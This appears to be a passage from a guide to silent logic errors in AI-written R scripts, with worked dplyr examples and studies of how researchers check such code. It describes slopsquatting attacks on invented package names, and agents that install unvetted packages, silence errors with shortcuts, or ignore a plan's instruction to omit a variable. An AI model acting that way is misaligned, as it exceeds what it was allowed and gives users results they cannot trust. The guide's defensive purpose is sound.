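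lintr's `object_usage_linter()` applies the codetools check too, but only to functions, so it skips most of an ordinary analysis script. Its help page also warns that it evaluates code and that users should not run it on code they don't trust. It is therefore unsuitable as a first check on a script from a chatbot.

### Invented names that cause no error

The last line of the script, `mean(visits$score, na.rn = TRUE)`, passes all five steps even though it contains the same misspelling as the line above it. R Documentation's *Arithmetic Mean* gives the function's form as `mean(x, ...)`, where the three dots accept any further arguments. `mean()` passes these arguments to a version of itself that matches the type of data in `x`. The version for ordinary numbers accepts `trim` and `na.rm` by name, and its own three dots collect everything else, including `na.rn`. Nothing uses `na.rn` after that,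 so R reports no problem.

In this case the mistake would probably come to light, because one of the scores is missing and the result is `NA`. If no scores were missing, the result would be right. An invented argument does more harm when it was supposed to change the calculation:

```r
mean(c(10, 20), weights = c(3, 1))
#> 15
weighted.mean(c(10, 20), c(3, 1))
#> 12.5
```

R's `mean()` has no `weights` argument, so the first line returns the ordinary mean. A model could easily write this line, because `average()` in NumPy, Python's main numerical package, does take `weights`. A reader who sees "weights" in the R code may conclude that the result is weighted.

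To catch this, one has to compare the argument with the version of the function that does the work:

```r
names(formals(mean.default))
#> "x" "trim" "na.rm" "..."
```

Checking against the argument list for `mean` itself would also flag the correct `na.rm`, because that list contains only `x` and `...`. The check is hard to automate because R chooses which version of the function to use when the script runs, based on the data. For dates, for example, it uses `mean.Date()`. An analyst can look up the help page for every function that accepts `...` and check any argument that is important to the result.

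dplyr can absorb a wrong argument in a different way. Its argument for grouping is `.by`, with a dot. If a script says `mutate(visits, m = mean(score), by = arm)`, dplyr takes `by` to be the name of a new column, fills it with the treatment names and calculates a single mean for the whole table.

A script can also call a real function from the wrong package. Both stats, which R loads automatically, and dplyr have a function called `lag()`:

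```r
x <- c(5, 7, 9)
x - dplyr::lag(x)
#> NA 2 2
x - stats::lag(x)
#> 0 0 0
```

dplyr's version moves each value down one place, so subtracting it gives the change since the previous value. The version in stats is for time series. It leaves the values where they are and changes the times attached to them, so the subtraction gives 0 everywhere (R also prints the time information, omitted here). A script that calls `lag()` without loading dplyr would report that nothing ever changed.

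When two loaded packages have a function with the same name, R uses the one from the package loaded last, which is said to mask the other. R prints a message about masking when it loads dplyr, but analysts see it so often that it is easy to ignore. The third step of the check reveals masking because `find()` lists the packages in the order R searches them, and R uses the first. Writing `dplyr::lag()` specifies which package to use, and the conflicted package turns every ambiguous name into an error.

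### How often models invent packages

Most measurements of invented names concern packages, because attackers can exploit invented package names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. Djire and colleagues cite an overall figure of 19.7% from earlier work in these two languages, but the models it covers are now old and mostly open-source.

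Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named. DeepSeek, the only one with public weights, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had closed. But the lowest rate had hardly improved since 2024, when the best model also invented 3.6%. The models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that can search an archive may do better.

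These rates are hard to measure accurately. Churilov later had to lower the first published figures by about a fifth, mainly because the first analysis had counted some correct names for loading Python packages as inventions. A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for loading it. R uses the same name for both, so a study of R would avoid this problem.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that 14.4% of the different Python modules (285 of 1,984) and 3.5% of the JavaScript packages (21 of 606) in code from real ChatGPT conversations were invented. The Python figure is much higher than Churilov's partly because the study counted each name once, however often it appeared. Popular packages appear repeatedly in real code, while 210 of the 285 invented modules appeared only once.

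None of these studies tested R, and neither did the other 2026 studies. Djire and colleagues tested small open models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) covered only Rust, and *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) covered Python, C++, Rust, Go, Java and JavaScript. *DARE* did test R, but its published failure categories don't count invented functions or packages separately.

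Models may invent packages more often in R than in Python. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented packages in 1.8% of its answers in JavaScript, 3.5% in Python and 11.0% in Rust. They suggest that the size of the archive matters, because a made-up name is more likely to exist by chance if people have already registered millions of names. At the time, JavaScript's archive held 3.4 million packages, Python's about 605,000 and Rust's about 170,000. R's archive, CRAN, has only about 25,000. But the three languages also differ in how much of their code models have seen, and three languages are too few to support a prediction for R.

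How the user phrases a request strongly affects whether a model writes code for a nonexistent package. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models impossible requests, many of them for packages that don't exist. When the request misspelled a real package, the models detected the error 86% of the time. When it named a fictional package with a believable, correctly spelled name, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so for all 22 fictional JavaScript and Rust packages. Someone who half remembers the name of an R package is therefore better off describing the task and leaving the name out.

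Asking the model to be more careful is unreliable. Zheng and colleagues found that neither giving models retrieved information about packages nor having them revise their own answers effectively reduced inventions in Rust. Djire and colleagues found that retrieved information helped in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. A lookup in the archive takes almost no effort and works equally well whichever model wrote the code.

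### Why an existing package may still be unsafe

The lookup shows that a package exists, but not that it is the right one or that it is safe. Spracklen and colleagues describe an attack, known as slopsquatting, in which someone could ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent and register malicious packages under those names. A user who later gets one of those names from a model will find the package in the archive and install it.

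The attack is practical because different models invent the same package names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of these names differed from a real package's name by a single character.

Few people seem to have registered such names so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 existed about six months later, and at least one had contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, because researchers also register names to protect users. Older malware is also a risk, because the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the archives removed it.

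These figures come from the main archives for Python and JavaScript, neither of which reviews a new user's first upload. CRAN checks new packages before it accepts them, which makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee that a package is safe. Installing from GitHub involves no review, so a call like `remotes::install_github("someone/package")` deserves more suspicion than `install.packages()`.

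A harmless package can also be the wrong one. Krishna and colleagues mention a Ruby package called `langchain` that appears unrelated to the well-known AI project of that name, whose official Ruby package is `langchainrb`. Before installing an unfamiliar R package, an analyst can open its CRAN page, see who maintains it and when it first appeared, and search its reference manual for the function the script calls. If the manual doesn't list the function, the model has probably invented either the function or a package name that happens to match a real package.

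An agent with permission to install packages can bypass these checks. It may call `library()`, get an error, and install whatever package has the missing name, and the finished script will show no sign of a problem. It is safer to let the agent install only packages from a list that a person has approved.

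## Which logic errors does R let through without complaint?

A script can have valid syntax, use only real functions and arguments, and still calculate the wrong thing. R stops with an error only when it has no rule for carrying out an instruction, and it has rules for many instructions that few people would write on purpose. For example, it can compare eight values with two by repeating the two, and it treats the number 12 as true when a condition is needed. People have long made these mistakes in R, so the scripts language models learn from probably contain many of them.

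The examples below use the `visits` table. At site A the drug scores are 10 and 14 and the placebo score is 8. At site B the drug score is 20 and the placebo scores are 12 and 16. Site C has a missing drug score and a placebo score of 9. This code stores the visits at sites A and B as `ab` and defines a function for the difference in mean score, drug minus placebo, ignoring missing scores:

```r
library(dplyr)
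ab <- visits |> filter(site %in% c("A", "B"))

arm_diff <- function(d) {
  mean(d$score[d$arm == "drug"], na.rm = TRUE) -
    mean(d$score[d$arm == "placebo"], na.rm = TRUE)
}
arm_diff(ab)
#> 2.666667
```

### Filters that keep the wrong rows

One easy mistake is to write `==` where the task needs `%in%`:

```r
visits |> filter(site == c("A", "B")) |> arm_diff()
#> 3
```

The `==` operator compares two vectors (R's name for sequences of values) item by item. The `site` column has eight values and `c("A", "B")` has two, so R repeats the shorter vector until it is long enough. This is called recycling, and RDocumentation's *Comparison*, the help page for these operators, says that the elements of shorter vectors "are recycled as necessary". UC Davis DataLab's *Appendix*, part of a set of teaching notes, explains that R therefore compares the odd positions only with the first value and the even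 positions only with the second.

| Row | Site | R compares it with | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | A | B | no |
| 3 | A | A | yes |
| 4 | B | B | yes |
| 5 | B | A | no |
| 6 | B | B | yes |
| 7 | C | A | no |
| 8 | C | B | no |

The filter keeps four of the six rows it should keep. The drug scores 10 and 20 average 15, the placebo scores 8 and 16 average 12, and the difference is 3. The result also depends on row order. If an earlier line of code sorts the table by treatment arm, the same filter keeps three rows and the difference is 0. In a large table where row order is unrelated to site, the filter would keep about half of the rows it should, so the averages would stay close to the correct values and only the counts would look low.

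R does warn about recycling when the longer vector's length is not a multiple of the shorter one's, as *Vectors & Recycling*, a chapter of an online guide to R errors, shows. Eight is a multiple of two, so R gives no warning here, but it would with a ninth visit. The same faulty line can therefore produce a warning on one month's data and none on the next. The correct line is `filter(site %in% c("A", "B"))`, which checks every row against both values.

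A second kind of faulty filter comes from using one name for two things:

```r
site <- "A"
visits |> filter(site == site) |> arm_diff()
#> 3.416667
```

The right answer for site A is 4. dplyr looks for a column before any outside variable, so both sides of `site == site` refer to the column. Every value equals itself, so the filter keeps all eight rows. In a loop over the sites, this line would return 3.42 every time, even for site B, where the difference is 6. Writing `filter(site == .env$site)` fixes the error because `.env` makes dplyr look outside the table. Renaming the variable to something like `wanted_site` also works and is easier to read.

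Names can clash inside a summary too:

```r
ab |>
  group_by(arm) |>
  summarise(score = mean(score), best = max(score))
```

This gives the best score as 14.67 for drug and 12 for placebo, but the correct values are 20 and 16. The first calculation replaces `score` with its mean, and the second then finds the maximum of that single number. The tidyverse manual warns that reusing names like this may lead to unexpected results. Giving the first result a new name fixes the error, as in `summarise(mean_score = mean(score), best = max(score))`.

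Filters also go wrong at boundaries. Suppose the task is to compare the arms among visits with a score of at least 10:

```r
visits |> filter(score > 10) |> arm_diff()
#> 3
visits |> filter(score >= 10) |> arm_diff()
#> 0.6666667
```

The first line keeps four visits and the second keeps five, because visit 1 has a score of exactly 10. Only the second matches the request. Many rows can lie exactly on a cut-off, because scores, ages and doses often take round values and people tend to choose round cut-offs.

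dplyr's `between()` includes both ends of its range. If a script divides the scores into bands with `between(score, 0, 10)` and `between(score, 10, 20)`, it puts three visits in the first band and five in the second, which makes eight scores out of seven. Visit 1 is in both. Writing the lower band as `score >= 0 & score < 10` removes the overlap.

### Missing values that disappear or turn into rows

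R can't tell whether a missing score is above 15, so the comparison `NA > 15` returns `NA`. `filter()` keeps only the rows for which its condition is true, and it drops a row when the condition is `NA`. That is reasonable for choosing rows to keep, but it causes trouble when the task is to remove some. Here the task is to remove visits with scores above 15 and count the rest:

```r
visits |> filter(!(score > 15)) |> nrow()
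#> 5
visits |> filter_out(score > 15) |> nrow()
#> 6
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Two visits have scores above 15, so six visits should remain. The first line also drops visit 7, whose score is missing, because "not `NA`" is still `NA`. `filter_out()` removes a row only when its condition is true, so it keeps visit 7.

*dplyr 1.2.0* (Vaughan, February 2026) introduced `filter_out()` with an example in which the task was to remove patients who had died before 2012 from a table of seven. The obvious code, `filter(!(deceased & date < 2012))`, removed four patients, although only one, Mark, was known to meet both conditions. Tina had died in an unknown year, Max had a date of 2010 but no record of whether he had died, and Sarah had neither piece of information. For these three, the combined condition evaluated to `NA`, and `filter()` drops such rows. Derek's year was also missing, but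 he stayed in the table because he was alive, which made the combined condition false whatever the year.

Before dplyr 1.2.0, correct code needed an explicit test for missing values, as in `filter(score <= 15 | is.na(score))`, where the vertical bar means "or". With several conditions, this becomes hard to read. Because `filter_out()` is new, models trained mainly on older scripts will probably keep writing negated filters for some time.

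Square brackets, the base R way to select rows, treat missing values differently:

```r
nrow(visits[visits$score > 10, ])
#> 5
```

Only four visits have scores above 10. The fifth row comes from visit 7, and it contains `NA` in every column, even those where visit 7 had values. `filter()` would drop this row, a difference from square brackets that the tidyverse manual describes. A model that translates a script from one style to the other can therefore change a count even though the logic looks the same. In base R, `visits[which(visits$score > 10), ]` fixes this, because `which()` returns only the positions where the condition is true.

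Missing values can also end up in a real category:

```r
visits |>
  mutate(level = case_when(score >= 10 ~ "high",
                           .default = "low")) |>
  count(level)
```

`mutate()` adds a column, and `case_when()` fills each row with the value beside the first condition that is true. The code counts five high scores and three low ones, but only two scores, 8 and 9, are low. The third visit counted as low has no score, so it meets no condition and gets the default label. In a table of patients, this would label everyone who missed a test as having a low result.

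The corrected version states both categories and uses another addition in dplyr 1.2.0:

```r
case_when(score >= 10 ~ "high",
          score < 10 ~ "low",
          .unmatched = "error")
```

This setting makes unmatched values an error, and missing values count as unmatched unless the code handles them, as Vaughan explains for a related function. The script now stops at visit 7 until someone adds a line such as `is.na(score) ~ NA`.

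### Leftover grouping

Suppose the task is to find what share of all visits falls into each combination of site and arm:

```r
visits |>
  group_by(site, arm) |>
  summarise(n = n()) |>
  mutate(share = n / sum(n))
```

`n()` counts the rows in each group. The last line looks as if it divides each count by the total number of visits, but it divides by the number of visits at the same site:

| Site | Arm | Visits | Share from the script | Correct share |
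|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | drug | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| A | placebo | 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| B | drug | 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| B | placebo | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| C | drug | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| C | placebo | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

When a table has two grouping variables, `summarise()` removes only the last one by default. The result here is still grouped by `site`, so `sum(n)` adds up the visits within each site. With one grouping variable, the same code works as expected because the result is ungrouped. A script that correctly calculates shares by arm can therefore start giving wrong answers when someone asks the model to break the results down by site as well.

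dplyr's developers know that this default surprises people. Tidyverse's *dplyr 1.0.0* (2020) says that changing it would be very difficult because a lot of existing code probably relies on it. The developers added a message instead, which says how `summarise()` has grouped the result. It is only a message, and the script carries on. According to the function's help page from Tidyverse, it doesn't appear if the user has turned it off with an option or if a function in a package makes the call. It also doesn't appear when no grouping is left, but then there is nothing to warn about.

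The safest correction is to group within the summary itself:

```r
visits |>
  summarise(n = n(), .by = c(site, arm)) |>
  mutate(share = n / sum(n))
```

Grouping with `.by` lasts for one operation, so the result is ungrouped. Tidyverse's release notes, *dplyr 1.2.0* (2026), list `.by` as stable after three years as experimental. In older code, adding `.groups = "drop"` to `summarise()` has the same effect.

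`mutate()` doesn't remove any grouping, and it gives no message about it either:

```r
ab |>
  group_by(arm) |>
  mutate(arm_mean = mean(score)) |>
  filter(score > mean(score)) |>
  nrow()
#> 2
```

If the task is to count visits with scores above the overall mean, the answer is 3, because 14, 16 and 20 exceed the mean of all six scores, 13.33. But the filter still works within each arm, so it compares drug scores with their mean of 14.67 and placebo scores with their mean of 12, and keeps only 20 and 16. Replacing the second and third lines with `mutate(arm_mean = mean(score), .by = arm)` gives the correct count.

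A related mistake is to average numbers that are already averages:

```r
ab |>
  group_by(arm, site) |>
  summarise(m = mean(score)) |>
  summarise(m = mean(m))
```

The first summary gives the drug arm a mean of 12 at site A and 20 at site B. The second averages these to get 16. For placebo, the site means are 8 and 14, which average to 11. The difference between the two averages is 5, whereas the pooled difference is 2.67.

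The drug mean at site A comes from two visits and the one at site B from a single visit, but the second summary gives them equal weight. A pooled mean gives each visit equal weight, which makes the drug mean (2 × 12 + 1 × 20) / 3 = 14.67. Comparing the arms within each site can be defensible, but the request was for pooled means, and the script departs from it only because it summarises in two steps. Summarising once, with `summarise(m = mean(score), .by = arm)`, corrects the error.

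### Expressions that R reads differently

In English, "a score of 10 or 12" is clear. A direct translation into R isn't:

```r
visits |> filter(score == 10 | 12) |> nrow()
#> 8
visits |> filter(score %in% c(10, 12)) |> nrow()
#> 2
```

R reads the first condition as "the score equals 10, or 12". It treats any nonzero number as true when it needs a true or false value, so the part after "or" is true for every row. Even the visit with the missing score meets the condition, because "unknown or true" is true. *Logical vectors*, a chapter of the textbook *R for Data Science*, gives the same warning about `month == 11 | 12`, which selects flights from every month of the year.

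R accepts this mistake silently only with numbers. It has no rule for treating a letter as true or false, so `site == "A" | "B"` stops with an error. A person who has seen that error might reasonably expect R to reject the expression for numbers too, and a model's code might reflect the same assumption.

Another example comes from the way R assigns values to arguments:

```r
mean(10, 14, 20) - mean(8, 12, 16)
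#> 2
mean(c(10, 14, 20)) - mean(c(8, 12, 16))
#> 2.666667
```

`mean()` averages only its first argument. In the first line, R takes 14 as the setting for `trim`, which removes extreme values before averaging, and 20 as the setting for `na.rm`, so the result is 10. The second call returns 8 for the same reason. The mistake is easy to make because `sum(10, 14, 20)` and `max(10, 14, 20)` do use all three numbers. R reports no problem because `mean()` accepts the extra values, just as it accepts the invented arguments that it ignores.

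R can also misread a column of numbers. Suppose the file has the word "missing" in place of the seventh score. R can't store a word in a column of numbers, so `read.csv()` reads the whole column as text. A filter then compares text with text:

```r
visits |> filter(score > 10) |> nrow()
#> 7
```

R converts 10 to text and compares the values alphabetically, starting with the first character, so "8" and "9" come after "10". The word "missing" comes after all the digits. As a result, every visit except the first gets through, when only four should.

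A script that notices the problem may correct it badly. R often stores categories as a factor, which consists of a list of labels and, for each row, a whole number giving the label's position in that list. Before version 4.0, released in 2020, `read.csv()` turned text columns into factors automatically, and older scripts contain many attempts to turn them back:

```r
f <- factor(visits$score)
as.numeric(f)
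#> 1 3 6 5 2 4 8 7
```

These are positions in the alphabetical list of labels, which starts with "10", "12" and "14" and ends with "8", "9" and "missing". For sites A and B, the drug visits now have the values 1, 3 and 5, and the placebo visits have 6, 2 and 4. The difference in means is −1, so the drug appears to lower the score. The correct line is `as.numeric(as.character(f))`, which recovers the scores and turns "missing" into `NA`. R warns that this line has introduced missing values, but it gives no warning for the wrong line. An agent that revises its code until the warnings stop could therefore replace the right line with the wrong one.

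### Joins that multiply or lose rows

A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, called the key. Suppose patients' ages are in a separate table, and patient 4 appears there twice, once as 62 and once, through a typing error, as 26:

```r
ages <- data.frame(id  = c(1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8),
                   age = c(34, 51, 47, 62, 26, 58, 39, 45, 70))

ab |> left_join(ages, by = "id") |> arm_diff()
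#> 4
```

`left_join()` keeps every row of the first table and adds the matching columns from the second. Visit 4 has two matches, so it appears twice in the result, once with each age. Its score of 20 counts twice in the drug mean, which rises from 14.67 to 16. The difference becomes 4, even though the calculation doesn't use age. If the script joins the full `visits` table instead, the sum of all scores also rises, from 89 to 109.

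dplyr gives no warning here. As Tidyverse's *Mutating joins add columns from y* explains, it warns only when two things are both true: a row in the first table matches several rows in the second, and a row in the second matches several rows in the first. The developers call this a many-to-many relationship. In the join by `id`, no row of `ages` matches more than one visit, so the second condition fails.

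However, if site B has three visits and appears twice in the table of sites, the join produces six rows for that site, and dplyr prints a warning. Each visit matches both site records, and a join adds every combination of matching rows, according to CRAN's *two table*, a guide that comes with dplyr.

| Join from `visits` | Rows | Difference at sites A and B | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| By patient, no duplicates | 8 | 2.67 | no |
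| By patient, patient 4 listed twice | 9 | 4.00 | no |
| By site, site B listed twice | 11 | 3.20 | yes |

dplyr's rule for when to warn about joins changed in 2023, which may mislead people who remember the old one. Version 1.1.0, released that January, warned whenever a row in the first table had several matches. According to the Tidyverse release notes, version 1.1.1 restricted the warning two months later to many-to-many joins, which are rarer and can multiply the number of rows much more. Base R's joining function, `merge()`, doesn't warn in either case.

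To correct the join, the script can state what relationship it expects:

```r
ab |> left_join(ages, by = "id", relationship = "many-to-one")
```

This allows each visit to match at most one row of `ages` and turns the duplicate into an error. Someone then has to find out whether patient 4 is 62 or 26. Removing identical rows with `distinct(ages)` won't help because the two rows differ. Adding `multiple = "first"` to the original join makes the result look right, but it keeps whichever age comes first. The equivalent Stata command drops duplicate IDs and keeps the first record. Singh and colleagues describe this as an error that looks fine on a quick read. An agent may well choose such a shortcut because it removes the error message without requiring new information.

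`inner_join()` can also lose rows, because it keeps only those with a match in both tables. If patient 2 has no entry in `ages`, and patient 4 has only one, the join drops visit 2 and the difference changes from 2.67 to 3. The tidyverse manual advises against inner joins in most analyses because they lose observations so easily. A left join keeps the visit and leaves its age missing. If every patient should have an age, `inner_join(ages, by = "id", unmatched = "error")` raises an error when one is missing.

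When dplyr joins tables, it treats two missing keys as equal by default. A visit with no patient number will match a row of `ages` with no patient number, and receive an age that may be someone else's. Setting `na_matches = "never"` prevents this.

The riskiest way to combine two tables is to place them side by side without a key. `bind_cols()` does this, matching rows only by position. Suppose a separate file of treatment arms lists the four drug visits first and then the four placebo visits. If a script attaches that column to the scores in their original order, visit 3 becomes a drug visit and visit 4 remains one. The difference at sites A and B comes out as −1. Both tables have eight rows, so R reports no error. A join by `id` would attach each arm to the right visit.

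### Errors that no rule of the language could catch

A stricter language could have raised an error in many of the cases so far. For example, R could reject a comparison of eight values with two, and dplyr could reject every duplicate key. But no such rule would catch `score > 10`, which is wrong only because the request was for "at least 10". The errors below also depend on facts that aren't in the code or the data.

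*Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists*, a post by an ecological modeller on the Bluecology blog, describes asking an AI agent to calculate the mean number of turtle nests per night. A field team had monitored the site every night for three months but recorded only nesting events, so dates with no nests did not appear in the data. The agent divided the number of nests by the number of different dates in the table, which gave the mean for only the nights that had at least one nest.

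The post doesn't give the figures, but invented ones show how much this can matter. Suppose the team monitors for 92 nights each year. In the first year it records 46 nests on 23 nights, and in the second year 92 nests on 46 nights. With one row per nest, the agent's method looks like this:

```r
nrow(nests) / n_distinct(nests$date)
#> 2
```

The faulty calculation gives 2 in both years. The correct line, `nrow(nests) / 92`, gives 0.5 for the first year and 1 for the second, so the number of nests per night actually doubled. The author's main objection is that means calculated without the empty nights aren't comparable between years or sites.

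A table of nests with missing dates is ordinary, so R can't raise an error. If the dates are missing because no turtles came, those nights should count as zeros, but if nobody was watching, they should stay out of the calculation. Only someone who knows the monitoring schedule can tell which is right, and that person has to supply the number 92.

Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, call an error a silent assumption-failure when the output looks correct but depends on a wrong assumption made earlier. Their hypothetical example is a file listing the companies in the S&P 500 share index, with one row per date and all the companies' codes in a single cell, separated by commas. If a model takes only the first code from each cell and calculates monthly returns, it produces a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the index.

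A model may point out such a problem even though R can't detect it. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this on data preparation tasks with known traps, such as incomplete coverage or unconverted units. When they made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow a procedure that included questions about hazards, the rate at which it pointed out the traps rose from about 0.74 to 0.90. Most of the improvement came from asking these questions during the planning stage and from more reliable submission of answers. Having the model criticise and retry its own work contributed little. Before the model writes any code, an analyst can likewise ask what it is assuming about rows that might be missing from the file.

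The last kind of error is a statistical model that differs from the planned one. Suppose the analysis plan for the trial says to compare the two arms at sites A and B without adjusting for site. In R, `lm()` fits a linear regression, and the formula inside it names the outcome on the left of the `~` and the explanatory variables on the right:

```r
coef(lm(score ~ arm, data = ab))["armplacebo"]
#> -2.666667
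coef(lm(score ~ arm + site, data = ab))["armplacebo"]
#> -5
coef(lm(score ~ ., data = ab))["armplacebo"]
#> -11
```

Only the first formula follows the plan. R uses the drug arm as the baseline because "drug" comes before "placebo" alphabetically, so the coefficients give placebo minus drug. Reading −2.67 as the drug's effect would reverse the finding.

The second formula adds `site`, which the plan excluded, and changes the estimated advantage of the drug from 2.67 to 5. In the third, the dot stands for every other column in the table, including `id`, so the regression treats the patient number as a measurement and estimates an advantage of 11. All three formulas are valid R, and adding a variable is often good practice. But a plan may exclude a variable for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a concern that the treatment itself changed it.

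The audit of economics and political science articles found this kind of error in published research as well. Singh and colleagues also give an example of code with a wrong comment. According to the comment, the analysis clusters standard errors by village, so that the measure of uncertainty allows for similarities between people in the same village. The code uses a different kind of standard error, which doesn't allow for them. R ignores comments when it runs a script, so it doesn't detect the mismatch.

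## Why is reading the code and its results not enough?

Most people check a model's script by running it, looking at the result and sometimes reading the code. These checks catch some silent failures but miss many. An agent's script runs whether it is right or wrong, a wrong number often falls within the range people expect, and a one-character mistake is easy to overlook in a long script. Reading the code is still worthwhile because someone who knows the subject can notice that a script answers the wrong question.

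### How researchers check the code

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a survey in July and August 2025, in which researchers described a recent programming task, how they used an AI tool for it and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Most of the researchers worked at US universities, and 56% used R. The authors could classify 506 of the accounts, and many mentioned more than one check.

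| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

These figures count only the checks that people mentioned, so they probably understate what people did. For example, anyone who looked at a plot must have run the code that drew it, even if they didn't mention it. Of the 55 researchers who described a statistical analysis, 7 mentioned no check other than running the code. Some were much more careful, including one who tried the code on a small data set with a known regression result.

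People's confidence in their own checking rose with their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone, but not with the number of checks they described. Experienced programmers described much the same checks as beginners. One respondent admitted to reading less of the code as it got longer and more complicated, and to just running it to see what happened.

Most of these researchers used a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and running a chatbot's code is a useful check. But researchers are now adopting agents too. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% regularly used a coding agent. Of those, 97% used AI to write analysis code. The true share of agent users may be lower, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered access to an agent. For anyone who switches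 from a chatbot to an agent, running the code loses most of its value as a check.

### What a user learns from a script that runs

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 scripts, of which 84 are right, 10 fail loudly and 6 fail silently. The split is illustrative, although it fits the estimates from Galiani and colleagues' test. Before anyone runs a script, the chance that it is wrong is 16%. If it runs and returns everything the user asked for, it must be one of the other 90, and the chance that it is wrong is:

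6 / 90 ≈ 6.7%

If 3 of an agent's 100 scripts fail silently and none stop with an error message, the chance that a script is wrong is 3% both before and after the user runs it, so the user learns nothing about whether it is correct from the fact that it ran.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a script is wrong, after it passes a check, are:

odds before the check × (chance that a wrong script passes / chance that a right script passes)

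Before checking whether the chatbot's script runs, the odds that it is wrong are 16 to 84. Wrong scripts run 6 times in 16 and right ones always run, so if the script runs, the odds fall to 6 to 84. The agent's scripts all run, whether right or wrong, so a successful run leaves the odds at 3 to 97.

The same rule applies to looking at the result. If 9 out of 10 wrong results and all right ones look plausible, a plausible result from the agent lowers the chance of an error only from 3% to 2.7%. A check is useful to the extent that wrong scripts fail it more often than right ones do.

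### A test against a published analysis

For example, in the University College London study *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat a medical analysis for which they already had the R script and the results. The original study, in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, covered 12 years of treatment at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for 7,802 eyes (the 2026 article also gives this as the number of patients). The eyes had neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision, and were treated with repeated injections into the eye.

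The analysis measured how long eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart), how long they kept it, and how long they took to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in three modes. Chat is a conversation in which the model cannot access the user's files on its own, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. Each mode received three kinds of prompt three times each, for 27 runs in total. In nine runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the other nine, it received a detailed plan from the researchers. One of these detailed-plan runs failed completely, which left 17 analyses to compare with the published one.

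The hazard ratio and the concordance are the two numbers from the published analysis that matter most here. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens at two values of a variable. The published ratio of 1.434 means eyes that could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at about 1.43 times the rate. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of eyes for which the model correctly predicts which one reaches the outcome first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

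| Analysis | Eyes included | Hazard ratio | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Code, aims only (all three runs) | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
| Cowork, aims only (run 2) | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Code, detailed plan (run 2) | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Cowork, detailed plan (run 2) | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

All six Chat and Code runs that started from the aims included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 in the analysis of reaching good vision, because they used a strict inequality, like writing `score > 10` for "at least 10". One Cowork run also included 5,794. Repeating a Chat or Code run would not have revealed the mistake, because every repeat contained it.

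The model's plans were much better than its code. All nine plans named the right statistical methods. The most precise one, from a Chat run, specified starting vision as a continuous measure in steps of five letters, but the script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, left the number of injections out of the model, but the code included it, and the hazard ratio was 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to show that good plans lead to bad code, but these cases show that approving a plan is no substitute for checking the code.

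The researchers' detailed plan corrected the number of eyes in seven of the eight runs that finished. The plan also included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the formula, with the reason. The model organised the data as the plan described but included the number of injections anyway. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio was 12% to 15% too low. In the other four, it stayed close to the published value, so a reader could not have told from the ratio that the formula was wrong.

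One of the Cowork runs with the detailed plan used Python instead of R. Its code divided each eye's follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows where the published analysis has 35,949. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. According to Wu and colleagues, this error was undetectable from the model's output alone. A higher concordance normally means better predictions, so someone choosing between the two analyses would probably have preferred the faulty one.

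Much of the work was good. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates how many eyes have reached an outcome by each date, while allowing for eyes that drop out of the data. Its median times were almost identical in all 17 analyses, at 2.03 or 2.04 years for reaching good vision. None of the original runs tested the regression's assumptions, but the language model did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers asked. These tests also showed that the published regression model violated one of its assumptions for several variables.

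The test used one model and one data set that people had already cleaned, with three runs for each combination of mode and prompt. The six runs that made the same boundary mistake are weaker evidence than six independent failures would be. The study therefore doesn't show how often such errors happen in general. The model could also retrieve the published results, which might have made the task easier, but it evidently didn't copy them. In a separate session it gave the number of eyes as 5,978, while in most of its runs from the aims alone it reported 5,794.

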